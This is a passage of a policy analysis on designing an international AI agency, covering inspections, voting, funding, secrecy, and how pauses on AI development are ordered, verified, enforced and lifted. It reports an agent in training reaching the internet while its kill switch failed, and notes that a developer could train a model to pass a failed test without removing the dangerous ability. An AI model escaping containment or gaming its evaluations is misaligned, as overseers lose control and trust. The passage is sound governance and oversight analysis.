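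The IAEA is also a poor model for deciding which countries to inspect. It applies full safeguards to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, because most frontier developers are there.

The nearest precedents are the treaties under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, and such treaties have nearly disappeared. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, one of two from the 2010s, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia had already stopped admitting inspectors in 2023.

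*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, an Oxford paper, raises a broader historical objection, finding no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. Chemical weapons fit that pattern, since armies that gave them up still had other ways to destroy the same targets. Whether AI has a substitute depends on what the red lines cover. A state could give up self-copying AI without losing much military power, but it would lose far more under a ban on training stronger models.

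### The founding instrument and the members

A full treaty would give inspectors the clearest right of entry, because each member would have to include that right in its own law. It would also take the longest to negotiate and approve. The first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate.

A framework convention is quicker because states first agree only on aims and procedures, then add protocols with specific duties. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed this in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, with a protocol on global public safety and security. The model worked for the ozone layer, where a vague convention in 1985 led to firm limits on chemicals two years later. But states could sign the convention, take credit for it and stay out of the protocols.

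A third option is to start with whoever is willing. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would begin as a coalition of states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies. Simon Chesterman teaches law at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would not wait for either to join. Countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore would build the institution first.

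The IAEA's history suggests that an AI agency could start work quickly and gain legal force later. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 under its own statute, and the NPT gave it most of its inspection work more than a decade later. An AI agency could likewise hire staff, build laboratories and test models by consent while governments were still negotiating the red lines. It might spend years writing guidance that nobody had to follow, so its founders would be wise to set a date for moving to binding rules.

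The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants every UN member state to sign the treaty, not just a coalition. Universal membership would leave developers no country where they could legally avoid the rules, but if the treaty could not take effect until everyone had signed, any one of 193 governments could block it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would start the agreement and use their influence to bring in others. That is faster, but states with no part in the negotiations may see it as two rivals dividing the technology between them.

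Taiwan needs a separate arrangement. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, and it doesn't belong to the UN or the NPT. It nevertheless admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues propose a similar agreement for the chip factories, which would let inspectors in without anyone having to settle Taiwan's status.

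### Who votes, and on what

Scher and colleagues would give the main decisions to an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. The council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve challenge inspections, all by consensus. A separate Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either council member could veto its decisions.

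The draft compares its council to the IAEA's Board and takes its challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty. But the Board has no vetoes. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, while under the draft a single objection stops it.

| Rule | Where it applies | Votes | If a council member is the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All council decisions in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Every member must agree | The suspect can block the decision |
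| Simple majority | Most decisions of the IAEA's Board | 18 of 35 to act, if all vote | Other members can outvote the suspect |
| Approval unless members object | OPCW challenge inspections | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | The suspect has no vote |

The practical case for a veto is that great powers rarely join a body that can outvote them on security, and an order they have approved is more likely to work. Without a veto, a majority could also misuse inspections to harass a rival or spy on it.

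But consensus gets harder as a council grows. If each member has an independent 90% chance of supporting a justified inspection, two members will agree to it 81% of the time, but ten will agree only 35% of the time. If one of the members is the suspect, the chance of consensus is close to zero.

The founders could reduce the problem by setting different rules for different decisions. Consensus makes sense for changing a red line or admitting a member, because states need to know what they have agreed to. Inspections could follow the OPCW rule, with an annual limit to prevent harassment. Technical staff could publish findings of fact, such as a chip count or a test score, without a vote, so that no member could vote to suppress them. The council would still decide the consequences.

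The draft also lets the Director-General immediately change a training threshold, the size of cluster that the rules cover or the list of restricted research if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This emergency power would let the agency respond to a sudden advance in training methods without waiting for a summit, though a council member could still use its veto.

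### Inspectors and their right of entry

An agency can borrow inspectors from governments or employ its own. Borrowing is quicker and often provides people with rare skills, but they may also take instructions from their governments. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on borrowed staff. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq, and the scandal helped end the commission. Its successor hired inspectors as UN employees.

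Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection. This protects against spies, but a state could block the inspection without a vote by rejecting every name. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, but these would help only if states had to object in advance. The agency could let each state strike, say, a third of the names once a year, and ignore later objections.

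The draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so keeping two inspectors on duty at each of 500 sites would require about 5,000. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about that many technical researchers. Most inspectors could be technicians who count chips and guard equipment, but the agency would also need a few hundred people who can test models and find flaws in a safety case. AI companies would offer those people far higher salaries.

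PauseAI suggests that developers should need the agency's approval before starting any training run above a certain size, and gives 1 billion weights as an example. A student could train a model of that size on 20 billion tokens in about five hours with 16 good chips. With a threshold that low, the agency would have to handle applications from universities and start-ups around the world, and might have little time left for the few runs that could cross a red line. A higher threshold, or automatic approval for familiar kinds of small models, would avoid this problem.

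The notice period also has to suit the technology. A site with 10,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 70 hours, so a state could finish a forbidden training run within the 108 hours that the chemical treaty allows before inspectors enter. The 24 hours' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues is probably too short for an operator to remove thousands of chips unseen, but files could be deleted in minutes, so records help only if the agency already holds hashes of them.

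### Paying for it

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council fund the agency and must agree on its budget. At first, the United States and China would be the only funders, so either could severely hamper the inspectors by blocking the budget or not paying.

A wider group of funders would make the agency less dependent on any single one. The American think tank SCSP proposed an international AI forum, FAIRR, and recommended that states pay most of its cost in proportion to their voting shares. Companies would contribute according to their market value, but would pay only a minority of the total, because a forum that seemed to belong to the industry would lose its legitimacy. Tying payments to votes encourages states to pay, but it also gives rich countries more control over rules that affect everyone.

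A levy on chips would divide the agency's costs according to who creates its work. A charge of $50 a year on each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would raise about $1 billion a year, and would be less than 0.2% of a chip's price. At $150,000 a year each, 5,000 inspectors would cost $750 million, leaving $250 million for laboratories and equipment. Governments would probably have to collect the levy and could withhold it, so the agency should keep at least a year's spending in reserve.

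### Keeping secrets

A state will not admit inspectors if it expects its companies' models or its military plans to leak. The agency therefore has to decide what inspectors need to see for each task and keep everything else from them.

| Question | What inspectors need | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are here? | Entry to the halls, serial numbers | Weights, code and data |
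| Did the chips do the declared work? | Access to cables, hashes, pass or fail results from a secure cluster | Message contents, unless a mismatch needs explaining |
| What can the model do? | Use of the model without its safeguards, in a sealed room | The weights file and the training method |
| Is the safety case sound? | Logs, relevant code, interviews with staff | Unrelated research and customer data |

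Answering the first two questions requires little disclosure. According to an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a scheme that combines verification hardware with a secure cluster is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Checking AI inside weapons would be much harder politically, because inspectors would have to examine the weapons themselves.

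Researchers outside government are working on the same problem. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers discussed how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure.

Answering the last question in the table requires the most disclosure. An assessor who has examined a company's code may remember a valuable idea, which no search on leaving the site can detect. The agency could assign assessors who do not work on competing models and bar them from joining a rival company for several years.

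Limiting how many people see a secret protects it better than relying on everyone's loyalty. If each of 5,000 employees had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking something in a year, at least one leak would be almost certain. If only 20 of them could see a particular secret, the chance that it would leak that year would be about 2%.

The draft by Scher and colleagues tells inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China to support their own verification efforts. This is a weakness because a French or Indian company would be revealing whatever it showed the inspectors to both superpowers.

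Whistleblowers face a greater danger. The draft protects their names, but a report about a secret project may contain details that only a few people know. If an engineer in China reported such a project, the Chinese government could receive the report and work out who wrote it. The technical body should therefore be able to withhold information from a state under suspicion.

Punishment is the last safeguard against leaks. IAEA staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for breaking it, as Scher and colleagues point out. But international officials usually have immunity from national courts for their official work, so someone has to lift that immunity before they can be prosecuted. The OPCW's rules let its Director-General do this after a serious breach. An AI agency would need the same power. Each member would also need to promise to prosecute its own citizens or hand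 them over, so that a spy couldn't escape trial by going home.

The rules should also distinguish a leak from a justified complaint. An inspector who believes the agency is covering up a violation needs a safe way to tell an independent official. Otherwise, the secrecy rules would protect the cover-up.

Inspectors should never hold a complete copy of a model's weights, because even a long prison sentence would not bring back stolen weights. They could instead test the model on machines the developer guards, provided they can confirm they are testing the right model.

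### Settling disputes

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the chemical weapons treaty. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council investigates. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action by members.

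Five days is fast for a diplomatic decision, but 10,000 chips can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The council also has the same weakness here as in its inspection votes, because an accused member helps judge its own case and can block a verdict.

Governments could instead send disputes to people outside the council. A standing panel of scientists could decide technical questions, such as whether a test was valid, and could have a second team repeat the test. Arbitrators could decide what the treaty means, with each side choosing one and those two choosing a third. The International Court of Justice would have more authority, but its cases usually take years, so it is better suited to disputes about principles than to disputes about recent activity at a data centre.

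### The designs side by side

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives most power to the two leading AI states. Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would rely on an international network of AI safety institutes. For models trained with more than a set amount of computation, the network would oversee audits of the model and of the developer's information security and internal governance, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

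Another approach is an international monopoly, in which only one international body could develop the most advanced AI. Many scholars and policymakers wanted such a monopoly for nuclear technology in the 1940s, and *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* recommends reconsidering it for AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe several milder versions, in which developers can still train smaller models but only a joint laboratory may train larger ones.

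| Design | Founding members | Who decides | Power over development | Main institutional weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, then others | A council acting by consensus | Bans large training runs and supervises smaller ones | Either founder can block action |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States that join the treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | Can pause development after an audit | Each institute belongs to a government with its own interests |
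| PauseAI | All UN members | An agency similar to the IAEA | Prior approval of training and release | A huge caseload, and states that refuse to sign |
| Chesterman and Hall | A coalition of the willing | An independent agency | Standards, evidence and advice, without licensing every model | Depends on others to act |
| International monopoly | The states that share control | One joint body | Does the most advanced work itself | States give up their own frontier projects |

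The network of institutes could start sooner than any other design with a power to pause, because several countries already have the staff. But a British or American institute would be judging companies that its own government wants to succeed. An institute from another country would be more independent, though the developer's government might not trust it with the model. Mixed teams could help, as long as the home institute couldn't overrule the others.

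The agency that Chesterman and Hall propose would be the easiest to create because states would give up the least. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build regulatory capacity and provide a forum for sharing information about frontier risks. It could also develop the methods and staff that a stronger agency would need. Scher and colleagues, whose design is the strongest in the table, also envisage stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so Chesterman and Hall's agency could become the first stage of theirs.

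### A military site in a state with a veto

Suppose satellite images show cooling equipment for about 10,000 AI chips at a Chinese army base that is not on the agency's register. The United States asks for an inspection. China replies that foreigners may not enter a military site. The same could happen with the roles reversed.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could veto an inspection on its territory, or agree to one in principle and then reject the inspectors. The inspection procedure would therefore work against every country except China and the United States, whose violations would matter most. The draft relies on the two countries' own intelligence to fill this gap, and allows forceful action as a last resort.

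The other designs do little better. The network of institutes could pause a project only if it found out what the project was, and China's own institute might be the only one with a chance of entering the base. PauseAI's agency could refuse a licence, but the people running a secret project would not apply for one. If China had stayed out of the coalition that Chesterman and Hall propose, it would have no duty to answer.

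Under an international monopoly, inspectors would only have to establish whether a large AI cluster existed outside the joint project, since any such cluster would be suspect whatever it was computing. This is partly why supporters expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring, though inspectors would still have to get close enough to identify the chips.

The IAEA faced a similar case in 1993, when it asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea after receiving intelligence about them. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. The Board found North Korea in breach by majority vote and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. The vote did not get inspectors into the sites, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

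States sometimes accept limited access instead. In 2015, Iranian staff took samples at the Parchin military base while the IAEA watched through cameras, and the IAEA then analysed the samples. Critics objected to letting the country under investigation collect the evidence. At a military data centre, inspectors could measure the electricity supply, check the outside cables and count chips in a few randomly chosen racks, while the army kept everything else hidden under covers. They would learn how much computing the site could do and whether it was connected to other sites, without seeing any military data.

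An agreement could make this the standard procedure for military sites. The accused state would have no vote on the inspection. It could propose other ways to show that it was complying, such as moving the chips to a declared site, but it would have to satisfy the inspectors within, say, 72 hours. If it failed, the technical staff would report to all members that it had not shown compliance. The state could still refuse entry, but it could not use its veto to block the report.

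## Ordering, enforcing and lifting a pause

A finding that a developer or a state has not shown compliance changes little unless the agency can also stop the work. The agency could require prior approval, so that work may not begin until it has accepted the evidence that the work is safe, or it could issue stop orders to halt work already under way. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, prior approval keeps the work on hold until someone resolves the doubt, whereas a rule based on stop orders lets it continue.

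### Who has to prove what

American law uses both rules, one for drugs and the other for dietary supplements. A company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A company can sell a dietary supplement without FDA approval, and the FDA must show that the product is unsafe before banning it. In 1997, the FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes, but it did not ban ephedra until 2004.

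Researchers disagree in the same way about AI. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti therefore looks for tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. A positive result would be excellent grounds for a stop order, but the trial could take months, during which the model could stay in use.

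Suppose the agency could estimate the probability that a model crosses a red line. A prior-approval rule might allow training only if that probability is below 1%, while a stop-order rule might let the agency halt training only if it is above 50%. On the same evidence, a model at 10% would be illegal to train under the first rule and legal under the second. With today's tests, many new models probably fall between the two limits.

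"Safety cannot be demonstrated" therefore means different things under the two rules. Under prior approval, it means that some claim the safety case depends on still lacks support when the agency decides, even if nobody has found anything wrong. A developer that withheld its logs from the assessors would fail for that reason alone. Under a stop-order rule, the agency needs positive evidence of danger, such as a successful attack on a test network. A gap in the safety case is not enough unless the rules make it a ground for stopping.

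A compromise is to let work proceed until there is a warning sign, then require the developer to show that continuing is safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule, which the company has adopted internally. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The company expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agency could set longer deadlines but keep pausing as the default.

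The rules must also cover what happens when the agency misses its own deadline. If no decision after, say, 60 days counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let through models that nobody has examined. If it counts as refusal, the agency can block a project indefinitely without giving a reason.

### Triggers in the main proposals

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a dangerous test result can stop work at several companies. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities, and any developer whose model fails pauses work on it. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme pauses work only after a model fails a test.

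Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority. The table lists them alongside the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of Scholefield and colleagues and the MIRI draft.

| Proposal | What starts a pause | Who makes it happen |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Published results that cause alarm | Each developer, under public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A failed test by an outside party | The developers, who enforce a contract on one another |
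| Mutual auditor | A failed test by an auditor they share | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A failed test that the law requires | A regulator |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | An audit that finds unacceptable risk, for models above a computing threshold | A network of AI safety institutes |
| MIRI draft | Nothing, because large training runs are already illegal | The United States and China, through the agency |

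Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and wanted legal requirements eventually. They doubted that developers would sign a binding agreement, and pointed out that a developer could break one and pay the penalty. They also saw that the leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its rivals, and that a company that had fallen behind might want one to catch up. No developer should therefore control the test used to pause the others.

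The scheme leaves "similar" undefined. If the word covers every large language model, one failed test stops the whole industry. If it covers only models with the same design and training data, a rival could continue with a model that has the same dangerous ability.

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues uses computation only to select models for audit. Earlier proposals set the threshold for such a filter anywhere from 10²¹ FLOP, in one by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, in PauseAI's. A pause depends on a judgement that the risk is unacceptable, so the institutes would still have to agree on what to do when an audit is inconclusive.

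The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues bans the largest training runs, whatever the evidence about a particular model. Before a smaller, monitored run can start, its developer must disclose the training code and data and estimate the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. If monitoring later reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency's technical body can halt that run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe.

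Scher and colleagues also define unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. This prevents a long argument over motives, but a company that exceeded the limits through an accounting mistake would face the same presumption as a secret weapons project.

### How much an alarm proves

If few models cross a red line, most alarms can be false even when the test is good. Suppose that 2% of models cross the line, and that a test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

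| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the line | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Stay within it | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are true. Ignoring them would still be reckless, because a failed test raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to 27%, while a pass lowers it to 0.2%. Alarms are more reliable when dangerous models are more common. If 20% of models crossed the line, about 82% of alarms would be true.

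Whether a 27% chance justifies a halt depends on how long the halt lasts. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the cost of stopping a harmless model, and H the harm from letting a dangerous one continue. Stopping is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

If H is 100 times the cost of a one-week halt, a week is justified when p is above about 1%. A year costs 52 times as much, so it needs a p above 34%. A single alarm, which puts p at 27%, would therefore justify stopping for a week but not for a year. A longer halt needs stronger evidence whatever the value of H, but nobody can measure H with any confidence, and a person who fears human extinction will put it so high that almost any alarm justifies a long halt.

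A second test can supply that evidence. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models again but only two or three of the 49 harmless ones. About 87% of the confirmed alarms will then be true, which is enough for the year. However, the second test will also clear about two dangerous models that the first one caught, so a model that fails one test and passes the other should continue only under closer monitoring.

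Independence between the two tests is a strong assumption. If half the false alarms came from a shared flaw, only about 39% of confirmed alarms would be true. The second team should therefore write its own tasks instead of rerunning the first team's.

These numbers favour a graded response, which might look like this (the time limits are illustrative):

| Stage | Who acts | What it takes | Time limit | If time runs out |
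|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional halt | The agency's duty staff | One failed test or a serious incident | 14 days | Work resumes, unless the developer has delayed the second test |
| Second test | A different team | New tasks that test the same ability | Within the same 14 days | As above |
| Full decision | The agency's decision-making body | A confirmed failure, weighed with the safety case | 30 more days | The halt continues, and the developer can appeal at once |
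| Appeal | An independent panel | An error in the test or in applying the rules | 30 days | The halt continues until the panel rules |

The short first deadline pushes the agency to work quickly, and the exception stops a developer from getting out of the halt by stalling. The halt stays in force during an appeal because an AI system's escape would be irreversible, while the agency can compensate a company for a lost month.

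An agency that tested 200 models a year would order about ten provisional halts on harmless models. Independent second tests would wrongly confirm only about one of these halts every two years. Alaga and Schuett worried that repeated warnings could make people ignore a justified one later. The agency could reduce that danger by treating provisional halts as routine and never announcing one as a finding of guilt.

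### What stops, and how inspectors confirm it

A stop order has to name the activities it covers. Alaga and Schuett would pause four: training the failed model and similar ones, releasing them, giving customers full access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research. They were less sure about stopping the research itself. The order should also list internal use separately, since a model can escape or damage a company's systems before any customer sees it.

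| Activity | How inspectors can confirm the halt | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hashes of the weights, power and current readings, recomputation | Training of a copy at an undeclared site |
| Internal use | Network taps, access logs, staff interviews | Use on systems that keep no logs |
| Release | Attempts to buy access, searches for published copies | Copies that people downloaded earlier |
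| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, accounting for computing time | Small experiments, and ideas that nobody writes down |

The developer would give inspectors a hash of the weights when training stops, and the weights would have to produce the same hash when it resumes. This check would not show what happened to a second copy, so inspectors would also have to account for the chips.

A halt is easiest to verify when the owner switches the chips off, because a meter at the site would show it. But somebody has to run the failed model to find out why it failed. Developers will also want to use idle chips for other projects, and Alaga and Schuett advise them to plan for this. Suppose the agency lets a site with 10,000 chips keep 500 running for safety work. Those 500 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months, so inspectors would have to watch them more closely than the 9,500 that were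 off.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times in 2026:

| Date | What stopped | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | New tests and monitoring before staff could use it again |
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Tighter isolation, with a separate check of each type of work before it resumed |
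| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Training without live internet access |

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the first pause began after the model failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. An agency that could order a pause only after a failed test would have had no grounds to act. Incidents and unexpected behaviour during ordinary use should therefore also be grounds for a pause.

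The August pause was narrow. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, it did not cover all research, all training or the products that customers use. Apart from the two-week stop, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller training runs continued. Some work on a model called Astra also stayed on hold until it could move to a more secure environment, and OpenAI moved safety research first. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra "may" have critical cyber abilities, and it tightened monitoring without waiting for certainty.

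These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop selected work, repair its safeguards and restart within weeks. They are much weaker evidence that a company would obey an outside order it disagreed with, because OpenAI chose what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to resume.

The company's rivals did not stop with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, or in OpenAI's case pausing some work, but that neither was halting development. The companies used the milder word "pacing". Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Such an agreement could break competition law,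 which is one reason Alaga and Schuett suggested using an auditor or regulator as a go-between.

The second long pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the 35-second halt system the company has since built keeps working when other systems fail, and the models stop if the halt system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 reported that work now stops automatically when a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

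The agency could require every developer to have such a system and test it with unannounced drills. But OpenAI's version stops models from producing output, so halting the text-prediction phase of training, which produces none, would need a separate control. The 35 seconds also doesn't include the time taken to decide on a pause. Under the August rule, staff could spend 30 minutes investigating an alarm before they had to pause.

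### What governments can already order

In the summer of 2026, the United States suspended two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A government acting under its own law can order a suspension without a treaty or votes from other countries, but those countries have no say in when it starts or ends.

Some members of Congress wanted broader powers. In August they were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that the push continued after the escape in September. Such a law would give an international agency someone to carry out its orders in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

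The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and require their providers to reduce serious risks. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties.

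These are mainly powers to issue stop orders, since a provider can release a model without the Commission's approval. They also depend on the European market. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission would have trouble using it to halt a training run in California or to act on an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face incident.

### Enforcing an order against a company

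An international agency has no police, so its members would have to promise to enforce its orders through their own courts and regulators. They would have to act quickly, because a company might finish a forbidden training run while a national court spent three weeks confirming the order. Members would need laws that make a provisional halt binding within hours and let the company challenge it afterwards.

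Fines alone may not be enough. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion under the European rule. If ignoring a three-month halt were worth $3 billion to the company, it would gain $1.5 billion even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. A penalty that grew with each day of disobedience would remove that incentive, and so would personal liability for the executives who ordered the violation.

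Cutting off a developer's computing supplies enforces a pause more directly. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and deny computing power to a developer that ignored one. This would stop a developer within minutes if it rents its chips. A developer that owns its data centres could finish its current training run, and an embargo on new chips would mainly affect its next generation of models. To stop the current run, the government would have to disconnect the site or send people in.

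Many governments can deny a company access to their markets without American or Chinese help. This hurts companies that sell abroad, but it has less effect on a company that uses its best models internally or works mostly for its own government.

Chips could enforce a pause. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this that their draft leaves out. With mutual kill switches, American and Chinese officials could each permanently shut down the other country's chip clusters. With multilateral licences, chips would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their permission. Misuse of either could do great damage, because the same chips may run hospitals, banks and power grids. A state could use its control over the chips to win an unrelated dispute, and a thief who stole the kill switch's codes could do the same damage.

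### Enforcing an order against a state

If a government is running the project itself, the agency can't ask that government to enforce the order. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, other members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These measures might persuade a government to negotiate, but they take months or years to work. They would also be expensive to use against the United States or China, because most other economies depend on trade with at least one of them.

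The draft allows "protective actions" as a last resort: cyberattacks to sabotage a superintelligence project, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could act on credible evidence that a state or other actor was breaking the agreement in order to build superintelligence, or was about to, even if the state had never joined. The attacker would have to act proportionately, limit harm to civilians, and publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. It could not seize territory or try to change the regime. Other members would promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression and not to retaliate.

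Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way in an emergency whether or not a treaty mentioned it, so writing down the limits is safer. A clear threat may also deter a government that would otherwise gamble on nobody responding. They cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

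The clause's safeguards are weaker than they look. Each state judges the evidence for itself before it attacks, and the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, reviews the attack only afterwards. The evidence could also be wrong, as it was when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had. If intelligence about secret AI projects had the same error rates as the test in the earlier example, nearly three out of four strikes based on a single alarm would hit a site that was following the rules.

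The legal basis for using force is also disputed. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a technology that might become dangerous later.

The greatest danger is escalation. Iran had no nuclear weapons when it was struck in 2025, but China, Russia and the United States have them. A president whose country had just lost a data centre and the people inside it would be under enormous pressure to retaliate, whatever a predecessor had signed. The attacked state might also not know whether the strike was the start of a wider war.

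Even a successful strike may only delay a project. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme. An AI project would be easier to move than a reactor, because a copy of the weights fits on a few disks. Force is most credible against small states and private groups, which have the fewest chips. An agreement between the two countries with the most chips would have to rely on each believing that the other would resume development if it caught a violation.

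### Evidence and votes for a restart

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the safety threshold for restarting could be stricter than the danger threshold for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise, a developer that knows which test its model failed can train the model to pass that test without removing the dangerous ability. Suppose a 5% success rate at cyberattacks triggers a pause. The agency might allow a restart only when the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is below 2.5% on tasks the developer has never seen. Meeting that standard takes about 120 attempts without a success. The gap between the two thresholds also keeps a model near the limit from being paused and restarted with every noisy result.

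The developer should also have to explain the failure. After an escape, it should have to find and close the hole the model used, even if the model scores low on a new test. Other developers that paused should be able to restart as soon as they show that their own models lack the ability, rather than have to wait for a competitor to finish its repairs.

Under the voluntary version of coordinated pausing, each developer decides for itself when to resume. Under a pausing agreement, the developers decide together, which would let a group of rivals keep the leading company paused. In the other two versions, the decision belongs to an auditor or a regulator, who has less to gain from it than the developers do.

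In an international agency, whether a halt continues or ends by default matters as much as who votes on it. If a halt lasts until members vote to lift it, a state with a veto can keep a rival's company shut down indefinitely. If it lapses unless members vote to renew it, a state can use its veto to end a justified halt. One solution is to let technical staff lift the halt on an individual model when it meets criteria published in advance, with the council voting only on changes to the criteria.

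The general halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would be much harder to end. It has no expiry date and could last for decades. Members would review the agreement every three years, but both the United States and China would have to agree to lift the central ban. Scher and colleagues suggest these possible conditions:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years, where alignment means making AI systems reliably act as people intend
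- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models
- a globally monitored project is ready to carry out further development with due caution

World leaders might add conditions for lifting a pause that concern unemployment or the concentration of power. Each condition would give governments another reason to continue the pause after researchers had solved the technical problem it was meant to address.

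The first two conditions are also hard to meet without experiments that the halt forbids. Researchers can build a long record of success with weak models, but the same methods may fail on a system that understands its tests better than its testers do. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the main training limit. The agency would need to use these exceptions, or it might never get the evidence to lift the halt.

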